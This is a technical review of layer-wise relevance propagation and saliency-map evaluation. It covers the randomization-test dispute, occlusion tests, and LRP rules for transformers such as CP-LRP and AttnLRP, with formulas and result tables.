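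Even in 2015, the derived rules were not better than LRP's older heuristic rules in every respect. Montavon and colleagues compared the two sets in the supplement to their paper. The derived rules gave more consistent results across networks without tuning, but the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left the reason for the older rules' advantages to future work.

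Sixt and Landgraf overstate the case against the theory when they write that its flaws explain why the heatmaps do not depend on the output. The same theory allows root points for LRP-0, whose heatmaps do depend on the class. It also permits z-plus, whose non-negative matrices make the heatmaps similar across classes, but it contains no warning about this effect.

The propositions do remove one reason for trusting a particular heatmap. LRP-0 and z-plus rank the small network's inputs in opposite order, yet a Taylor expansion supports each rule, using that rule's own root points. The existence of a supporting expansion therefore doesn't help a user choose between them.

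Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory and recommended methods with simpler justifications, such as testing which information a user can delete without changing the output. Others have kept the theory and tried to choose better roots. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from the finding that roots can lie outside the region where the network is linear, and treats choosing them as an optimization problem.

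## Is randomizing the network a fair test? (2018–2026)

Deep Taylor decomposition cannot establish which LRP rule is right, so the case for a rule depends on tests. One is the parameter randomization test, in which a heatmap should change when random weights replace the trained ones. LRP's developers replied that this test scores noisy heatmaps too high and good ones too low. They showed that it is a poor way to rank methods, but they did not answer the criticism that z-plus heatmaps do not depend on the class.

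### The first experiments

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception V3, which they randomized in 17 steps from the output down, and on small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM changed along with the weights, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed on every network because its heatmaps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation heatmap was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights.

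In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks learned no real connection between images and labels, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation heatmaps changed, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, which an observer could easily accept as an explanation.

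Adebayo and colleagues compared these heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The two looked strikingly similar. The researchers concluded that people cannot judge by eye whether a heatmap depends on the network, and that methods which fail the tests are unsuitable for finding faults in a model. But they described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

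These experiments tested LRP only in an appendix, using the epsilon rule on handwritten digits. Later work extended the criticism to other rules. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from the top down and found that deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and a standard composite LRP rule were insensitive to the upper layers. They also tested the epsilon rule but did not list it among the insensitive methods. Sixt and colleagues had already found that the z-plus rule was insensitive to the upper layers, though composite heatmaps did change in their tests.

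### Signs and black pixels

An early workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that trained and random networks produce similar heatmaps. The first objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), inventors of integrated gradients. *A Note about* traced the result for integrated gradients on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis.

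The first was to include black pixels. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel a relevance of zero, whatever the network, and about 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two heatmaps rank the other two in opposite order. Those two are the only pixels whose relevance can differ, yet the heatmaps' rank correlation is 0.98.

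The second was to ignore the signs of the relevances. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. They got almost the same value, 0.42, by multiplying the image by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image itself. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

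Adebayo and colleagues took up these concerns in their longer paper and reported correlations both with and without signs. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many more randomization steps. The same should hold for LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, where it equals gradient times input. Users can see the effect of randomization in a signed LRP-0 heatmap but may miss it if they look only at brightness.

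### Two tests that disagree

LRP's developers gave their main reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, published at a leading computer vision conference in 2023. Five of its six authors also co-wrote the founding LRP paper. The 2023 paper compares the randomization test with an occlusion test on three image classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images.

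For the occlusion test, the developers replaced the 30 highest-relevance patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The order reversed under randomization. The developers found this surprising because they regard the tests as parallel, since one randomizes the image and the other randomizes the network.

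But the two results are compatible, and both tests could be fair. A method that always outlined the main object in a picture, whichever class the user asked about, would do well under occlusion because blurring that object would lower the network's confidence. It would still fail the randomization test, because randomizing the upper layers would not move the outline.

### Noise gets the best score

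The developers' first argument concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. For heatmaps A and B, it multiplies a comparison of their average values by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. The expression equals 1 if the heatmaps are identical. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the numerator is just C. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the result is then about 0.005.

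The developers prove that two heatmaps can have a lower expected score than an unrelated pair only if their covariance is negative. They show the same for rank correlation and for squared differences between rescaled heatmaps. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would therefore get the best possible result. For example, in the calibration figures that Adebayo and colleagues published, the similarity between a gradient heatmap and random noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four of their measures.

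Since gradients in deep networks resemble noise, the developers argue that the test gives gradient methods an unfair advantage and cannot separate the effect of the new weights from the noise in the heatmap. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change.

The noise argument is a weaker defence of the methods that fail the test. A gradient heatmap looks noisy, but the same network and image always produce the same one, so any change for a given image must come from the weights. Noise can also explain only why a poor method passes, not why the z-plus heatmap of a partly random network looks like that of the trained one. Zheng and colleagues mention a later fix to the test that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise.

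Some researchers still treat passing the test as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in heatmaps, applies the test with unsigned rank correlation and takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a heatmap that misdescribed the weights could score just as low.

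### What survives when the upper layers are random

The developers' other arguments concern the network. A test that randomizes layers starting from the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of its steps, so *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* treats the network as two parts, f(x) = g(φ(x)). The lower part φ keeps its trained weights and the upper part g gets random ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, g cannot either, and a good heatmap should give that pixel no relevance before or after randomization.

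They illustrated this with VGG-16, leaving everything up to layer 12 intact and randomizing the rest with five different sets of weights. They made the heatmaps with a composite of the gamma rule and LRP-0. In a photograph of a man holding a fish, the outline of the fish stayed relevant and the lake surface behind it stayed irrelevant. A heatmap of the activity in layer 12 alone showed much of this pattern.

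This argument implies that the heatmaps should have some minimum similarity, but it does not establish how much. It explains why the lake stays dark, but not why the bright parts should keep their relative brightness. It also cannot explain heatmaps that stay the same when every weight is random, as guided backpropagation's did, because the network then has no trained lower part.

#### Skip connections

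The developers' next example is ResNet-34, a network with skip connections. They randomized a single layer near the top and compared the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained strongly correlated, and the LRP heatmap for the correct class barely changed.

They then split the heatmap into relevance that passed through the skip connection and relevance that passed through the random weights. The first part stayed practically the same, while the second changed a great deal but was small. In a simplified example, a neuron receives 9 through the skip connection and 1 through the weights. If random weights turn the 1 into −0.5, the total falls only from 10 to 8.5, so a heatmap that changed completely would be wrong.

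This is the developers' most convincing case, since they show that both the output and the heatmap stayed nearly the same. However, they randomized only one layer. The usual test starts with the last dense layer, which no skip connection bypasses in these networks. Once that layer is random, the output for "fish" is no longer related to fish, no matter how much of the signal from the layers below is intact.

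#### Strongly active channels

The last argument applies to any ReLU network. Suppose a neuron receives input from a strong group and a weak group of neurons, where every output in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. Suppose also that the neuron's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Let L be the total contribution of the strong group and S that of the weak group. L varies much more than S because the strong group's outputs are larger.

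The ratio S/L follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails. If L is positive, the probability that S is at least as large as L is no more than

1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(n_S/n_L)

and n_S and n_L are the sizes of the groups. For equal groups and K = 5, this is 6.3%. The theorem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* is worded as if the formula gave the probability that L is positive and S exceeds it, which would be half as large, 3.1%. The proof, however, assumes that L is positive. If only the sizes of the contributions matter and not their signs, the limit is 12.6%. The weak group also has a better chance when it is larger: with nine times as many neurons, the figure of 6.3% rises to 17%.

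The developers estimated these probabilities from the activity of their three trained classifiers and found them low in practice. They conclude that regions with strong activity will probably dominate the heatmap whatever the weights in the layers above, so randomizing those weights should leave heatmaps partly unchanged.

The theorem covers only one neuron, and the signs of the contributions limit what it implies. Random weights are as likely to make the strong group lower the output as raise it, so a good heatmap should show many of the same regions but with different signs. The developers acknowledge that the test is especially misleading when researchers ignore signs. But z-plus never assigns negative relevance when explaining a positive score, so its heatmaps cannot show these sign changes.

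The argument also doesn't explain why some methods pass and others fail. The developers infer high relevance from strong activity using a property they prove for both the alpha-beta rule and gradient times input. If that property were enough to keep heatmaps stable, gradient times input would fail the test too. However, randomizing the network preserves the outlines in its heatmaps but not the signs of the relevance scores.

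Zheng and colleagues tested the role of strong activity on VGG-16. They started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two heatmaps looked different when the pass started from lower layers, but from higher layers they were almost the same and both resembled the original heatmap. Strong channels are therefore not needed to keep the heatmap stable. One would also expect this result if the layers below erase most differences in the relevance they receive, as Sixt and colleagues found.

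### What the developers concede

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, the developers agree with the idea behind the test, that changing a network's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore the explanation. They would use the similarity score only as a "binary test" of whether randomization has any effect. Their 2022 preprint objected to using the score to choose between two methods that both pass, while the published version objects to using it to choose between methods at all.

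A yes-or-no test needs a threshold, and they do not give one. Z-plus passes if any measurable change is enough, since a finite network never converges completely, but it fails in many networks if the change must be large enough for a user to see.

The developers suggest leaving out features that the lower layers ignore, or the part of the heatmap that passes through skip connections. These changes would make the test fairer but would have to be worked out separately for each architecture. The developers also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strongly active features first. That would avoid their objection, but it starts with the layers that most influence a z-plus heatmap and reveals little about the upper ones.

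They add that the test's relevance to real use is unclear, since nobody deploys a network with random upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues had argued in 2020 that a programming error could accidentally reset a network's weights, but their own study of 54 people suggests that this would rarely matter. Participants rejected a dog-breed classifier with a random top layer because it gave the wrong breeds, and they rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

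Sixt and colleagues showed that z-plus gives nearly the same heatmap for two different classes even when no weights are randomized. This is a practical problem for a doctor who wants to know what in a scan counts for one diagnosis and what counts for another. The developers' reply does not address this finding. The shared lower layers justify some similarity, but the upper layers still hold the information that separates the classes, and skip connections cannot explain why that information is missing from the heatmap.

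### Heatmaps that partly redraw the input

Zheng and colleagues' input-alignment account of z-plus heatmaps can also explain why these heatmaps do well under occlusion. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave an earlier version of the account for guided backpropagation. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, they proved that the method approximately reproduces the input image in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters.

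The reason is geometric. Suppose an input points to the right in a plane, and eight weight vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, with the first 22.5° above the input. The four vectors that point to the right switch their neurons on. If the backward pass adds these four with equal positive coefficients, the vertical parts cancel and the sum points exactly along the input. If it adds the upper two and subtracts the lower two, the sum points straight up, at a right angle to the input. The ordinary gradient mixes signs in this way, but guided backpropagation drops the negative coefficients, so with enough random filters its result depends little on which class supplied the coefficients.

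Convolution makes it easy to get a recognizable image from a random network because each filter covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues got a recognizable cat from a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but a random dense network with 4,096 hidden neurons produced only noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller picture, the dense network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

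Training makes the copy less complete. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so plain patches disappear, and higher layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues tested which layers do this by giving VGG-16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it. The guided backpropagation heatmap became cleaner with each additional trained convolutional layer, but training the dense layers made almost no difference.

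They also made heatmaps for two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two heatmaps differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the gradient. In another example, they altered a picture of a panda so slightly that a person would still see a panda, but the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same.

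Zheng and colleagues treat guided backpropagation and z-plus as forms of a single "negative filtering rule", which leaves out terms pointing away from a layer's activity. Guided backpropagation leaves out neurons with negative relevance, and z-plus leaves out negative weights. Zheng and colleagues assume only that the weights favour no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed that the weights were normally distributed.

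They checked this difference by randomizing VGG-16 in three ways. Normally distributed weights and weights spread evenly around a ring both gave heatmaps close to the input. Weights drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions over others, gave heatmaps that matched the input less closely and had distorted colours. The choice of randomization method can therefore affect the test's result.

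This account also explains why the randomization and occlusion tests conflict. New random weights also point in all directions, so the backward pass still tends towards the input and the heatmap changes little. The pixels with high relevance are those that many active neurons respond to, so removing them disrupts the network regardless of class. A heatmap can therefore do well under occlusion without showing why the network chose one class over another.

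### Tasks where the random network should look different

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a method fail the randomization test unfairly. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a saliency map should highlight it for a trained network and may well highlight it for a random one too. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object near the centre.

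They therefore built tasks in which part of the image does not matter. In one task, a digit sometimes appeared with a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and a second to recognize the added shape. In another task, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. A network they adapted to this task was about 77% accurate.

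In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant object in the trained network, but both objects in the random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed the randomization test. They conclude that earlier failures may be due more to the tasks than to the methods, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

They tested neither LRP nor any other modified rule, and they judged the heatmaps by eye. Their result also fits the input-alignment account. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers, and a heatmap that shows what these layers let through will omit them. On the CLEVR scenes, z-plus heatmaps similarly depended on the question but hardly changed with the answer. Neither result shows that heatmaps can differ between two classes of the same network.

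Such a heatmap can still help find some faults. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. When they compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the background, the composite LRP rule that had ignored VGG-16's upper layers scored 0.69, the same as gradient times input. But a heatmap that partly redraws the picture may show the background even if the network doesn't rely on it. To conclude that the network does, a user would also need a heatmap from a network that doesn't rely on the background, for comparison.

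### Is the occlusion test any fairer?

The developers' case depends on the occlusion test, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* acknowledges two of its weaknesses. Altered images are partly implausible, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because it has lost evidence. The result also depends on how the experimenter alters the images, as Montavon and colleagues had warned. Zheng and colleagues warn that masking creates artefacts and that the results depend on how much of the image is masked.

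The developers used blurred patches to keep the altered images closer to natural ones. Blurring preserves a patch's colours but removes its texture, so it changes a patch of fur much more than a patch of clear sky. This may favour methods whose heatmaps mark edges and texture, as those of guided backpropagation and z-plus tend to do, regardless of what determined the network's answer. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of these methods' lead comes from this effect.

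Occlusion has the advantage of examining the trained network, as the developers point out. It is therefore the better test of whether the highlighted pixels affect the score. But to test class sensitivity, an experimenter would need pictures with two objects and have to check that removing the pixels marked for the first object lowers that object's score more than the second's.

Because the results depend so heavily on these choices, researchers need to report them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, proposes a ten-item checklist for doing so and argues that every attribution method makes assumptions. It sorts these assumptions into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, how to alter the input, and what quantity to conserve. The last choice matters most for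 LRP, so a heatmap labelled only "LRP" omits the rule used in each layer, which is the information a reader needs most.

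## Relevance propagation in transformers (2022–2026)

The disputes described so far concern networks built from weighted sums and simple activation functions. Language models are transformers, which also contain attention and normalization layers. LRP's original rules do not cover these layers, so its developers had to design new rules.

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention head mixes these vectors. For each position j, it gives every token i a score q_ij, and the softmax turns the scores into weights p_ij that are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average

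y_j = Σ_i p_ij·x_i

The score q_ij depends on the token x_i and on the query x′_j, the vector at the position that collects the information. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides the results by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant.

LRP-0 equals gradient times input when every activation function passes through the origin and is linear on each side of it. Attention breaks this condition because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and LayerNorm breaks it because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

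### Holding attention constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what gradient times input does in these layers. Two of LRP's original developers, Montavon and Müller, were among the authors. In an attention head whose scores and token vectors average to zero, the relevances satisfy

Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2·Σ_j Cov_j(q, x)·∂f/∂y_j

The last term contains the covariance between the scores and the token vectors. This covariance is rarely zero because the head computes the scores from those same vectors, so attention adds or removes relevance.

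LayerNorm removes nearly all of the relevance computed by gradient times input. Doubling every input to the layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products of the inputs and their gradients sum to almost zero. The fraction of relevance that remains is ε/(ε + variance), or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶. In a digit classifier, the total relevance from gradient times input was almost anticorrelated with the network's output.

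Ali and colleagues therefore treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer with weights p_ij, to which LRP-0 applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj) · R(y_j)

The LayerNorm rule has the same form but replaces p_ij with 1 − 1/N when i = j and −1/N otherwise, where N is the number of values averaged. The scaling factor cancels. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

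The test started from an empty input, restored the parts in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On the SST-2 collection of film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the LayerNorm rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. The LayerNorm rule helped more than the attention rule on all nine datasets, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

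### Passing relevance through the softmax

CP-LRP gives no relevance to the scores, so it cannot show why the network attended to one token and not another. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed at Fraunhofer HHI, passes relevance through the scores as well. Write the head's output as O = A·V, where A holds the attention weights and V the values, which are linear transformations of the tokens. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor:

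R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji·V_ip / (2·O_jp + ε)) · R(O_jp)

The values receive the other half by the same formula, summed over j instead of p. For a softmax with inputs x_i and outputs s_i, the rule is

R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i·Σ_j R(s_j))

This rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by noting that a softmax over N tokens gives each token a weight of 1/N even when all the softmax's inputs are zero. They treat this as a hidden bias, which may absorb relevance.

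AttnLRP derives its softmax and LayerNorm rules from deep Taylor decomposition, but with different reference points. It expands softmax around the actual input and LayerNorm around zero, because expanding LayerNorm around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance. The theory allows either reference point, so the choice depends on the desired result, a freedom that Sixt and Landgraf had criticized.

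An attention head with two scalar tokens, x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, shows how the methods differ. If the query is x′ = 1 and each score is the token times the query, the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.762.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Query x′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |
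| Fall in output when set to zero | 1.031 | 0.031 | 0.762 | – |

In this example, gradient times input assigns relevance totaling more than twice the output. CP-LRP conserves relevance exactly, so the total equals the output, but it assigns none to the query, even though setting the query to zero would reduce the output to zero. AttnLRP gives the query some relevance and loses 0.171 to the softmax. Gradient times input violates conservation most but comes closest to the effects of zeroing each number, so restoring conservation does not by itself make a heatmap more faithful.

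Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing the most relevant inputs first, then the least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area is better.

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2-7b, film reviews | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
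| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best on all three, but on the image transformer it used the gamma rule in the linear layers. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the new attention rules account for only the remaining 0.13 of AttnLRP's lead. For the language models, which showed no visible noise, Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule with both methods. The gap on Llama 2 is therefore better evidence for AttnLRP's other rules.

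Achtibat and colleagues also asked Mixtral 8x7b questions about short texts and checked whether the most relevant token was in the answer. It was in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. They attribute the difference to Mixtral's expert layers, which contain additional softmaxes and products. They acknowledge that a model may also use words outside the answer.

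### The gradient of a modified network

Ali and colleagues had noticed that their rules need no special software, because a programmer can mark the attention weights and scaling factors as constants and then compute ordinary gradient times input. Leila Arras and colleagues proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the same approach works for every rule in CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

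With square brackets around whatever the backward pass treats as constant, they replace an activation function g(z) by

z · [g(z)/z]

and, for AttnLRP, a product a·b by

½·a·b + [½·a·b]

The first expression still has the value g(z), but its slope is now g(z)/z, the ratio the epsilon rule uses. The second still has the value a·b, but its slope with respect to a is b/2 instead of b, so a receives half the relevance. The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient times input.

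LRP in a transformer is thus a gradient product again, but the gradient is that of a modified network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls this network a "replacement model", which has the same forward pass as the original but a different backward pass. Under CP-LRP, the replacement model is a linear function of the token vectors, and the heatmap shows the terms of that function.

In a ReLU network, the corresponding linear function is exact throughout the linear region around the input. CP-LRP's replacement is only guaranteed to match the transformer at the input itself, because a slight change to a token changes the real attention weights but not the frozen ones. The criticism that LRP merely repeats the gradient therefore no longer applies in its original form, but the heatmap is also no longer guaranteed to show the network's true slopes. Experiments would have to show whether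 the altered slopes are more useful.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested this on components inside the network. Activation patching replaces one component's output with its output for a different text and measures how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient. RelP replaces that gradient with LRP's coefficient and holds the attention weights constant.

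The RelP experiments used 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a ring to", where the model has to supply A. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP's. RelP also did better across the other seven models tested, most clearly for feedforward layers and for the running sum that the skip connections carry. Swapping names is a large change, and the true gradient can predict the effect of such a change less accurately than an altered gradient does. These results concern internal components, so they do not show that heatmaps over input tokens are equally accurate.

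### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. A model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a heatmap attributes the difference between the two logits to the input tokens. The heatmap should highlight the verb's subject. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, which a poor method might highlight instead.

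The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit is a rival method that also holds attention constant.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
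| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Ordinary gradient times input was no better than chance on GPT-2, while the modified version found the subject in at least about 70% of sentences. But AttnLRP was the best method only on Llama. It tied with the plain gradient on BERT and did worse than CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. Results were similar for the larger model in each family, except that AttnLRP beat the gradient on the larger BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes, since the models have mostly similar components. A user with a new model therefore cannot tell in advance which attention rule to trust.

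### The same function with two explanations

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AttnLRP's rules for products and for the softmax. Its first argument uses implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks computing the same function must receive the same explanation. Earlier work had shown that rearranging a network's ReLUs can make LRP violate this axiom.

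Their example is y = x1·x2·x3 with values 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two. Since AttnLRP halves the relevance at each product, the order affects the result:

| Order of multiplication | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24, whatever order the program multiplies them in. Ordinary gradient times input also assigns 24 to each number, because a gradient depends only on the function. The halving rule restores conservation, but its results do not depend only on the function. Achtibat and colleagues' rule for products of any length would assign 8 to each number, but attention multiplies its factors in stages, so AttnLRP applies the rule to two factors at a time.

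You et al. confirmed the problem in a small handwritten-digit classifier with linear attention. This form of attention omits the softmax, so its output is Q·Kᵀ·V, where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. Multiplying Q and Kᵀ first gives the same result as multiplying Kᵀ and V first. They built both versions with the same weights, and both classified 85% of digits correctly, but the correlation between their AttnLRP heatmaps was only 0.79. For integrated gradients, which satisfies the axiom by design, the correlation was 1.

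You et al. also compared the heatmaps with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when one pixel is removed. The correlation with these scores was 0.07 for one version of AttnLRP, −0.07 for the other, and −0.37 for integrated gradients. Satisfying the axiom therefore does not ensure agreement with interventions. The negative correlations need careful interpretation because You et al. first scaled each heatmap to sum to 1. If a heatmap's total is negative, this scaling reverses the sign of every value in it, which also reverses the sign of the correlation.

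The axiom matters less if the user wants to know how a particular program reached its answer, since two programs can compute the same function in different ways. But the order of a matrix multiplication is chosen to reduce computation, and few users would want that choice to affect their heatmap. CP-LRP may have the same weakness, because its result depends on which factor it treats as constant, but You et al. did not run this test on it.

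### Agreement with leave-one-out

Their second argument concerns the softmax. When several scores are high but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the local slope is a poor guide to what would happen if one token were removed. A rule based on that slope may then misplace relevance. They add that a softmax with equal inputs produces equal weights, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that may not matter. This added point is less convincing as an objection to the softmax rule. If all the scores are zero, AttnLRP's formula passes no relevance down to them, and any even spread comes through the values, where CP-LRP behaves the same way.

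To isolate the effect, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, on two BERT models trained to classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time and correlated the fall in the logit with each token's relevance. They also removed tokens cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, and measured the gap between the two curves.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
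|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.)

On SST, skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. On IMDB, whose reviews are longer, it made almost no difference. You et al. then skipped the softmax in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, skipping it in the last six gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere, while skipping it in the first six gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers, but the IMDB results support this only weakly. On IMDB, the highest correlations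 (0.30) came from skipping it in the first seven to nine layers, and skipping it in just the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20.

In the last row of the table, leave-one-out scores ranked the tokens worse than either version of LRP when many tokens were removed. The difference was small on SST, but on IMDB leave-one-out's gap was less than half of AttnLRP's. This raises a question about using leave-one-out to judge faithfulness. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", removing one word may change little because the other remains, so leave-one-out underrates both. Low agreement with leave-one-out shows that a heatmap cannot predict the effect of removing single tokens, which is a narrower fault than being unfaithful.

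Achtibat et al. partly address the criticism by showing that AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP in cumulative removal on a much larger model. You et al. also found that AttnLRP did better on SST, but CP-LRP did better on IMDB. They acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a toy network, and that masked text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. As a remedy, they suggest a single rule for a whole attention block, so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters, but they have not developed one.

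### Rules for single operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of to each type of layer. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 computation steps in 15 networks, including language, speech and image models, without any network-specific code.

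The main difficulty is that deep learning software saves only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software discards a and b, although LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and leaves a placeholder, called a promise. It continues back through the network until it finds values from which it can recompute the missing ones, then completes the division.

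On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between removal curves, compared with −0.003 for gradient times input. Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax, so passing relevance through the softmax brought no measurable benefit here. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and an established LRP library scored 1.69. In a question-answering test, the token DynamicLRP ranked most relevant lay within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large, but Lee and Millan Arias tested no other method on these models.

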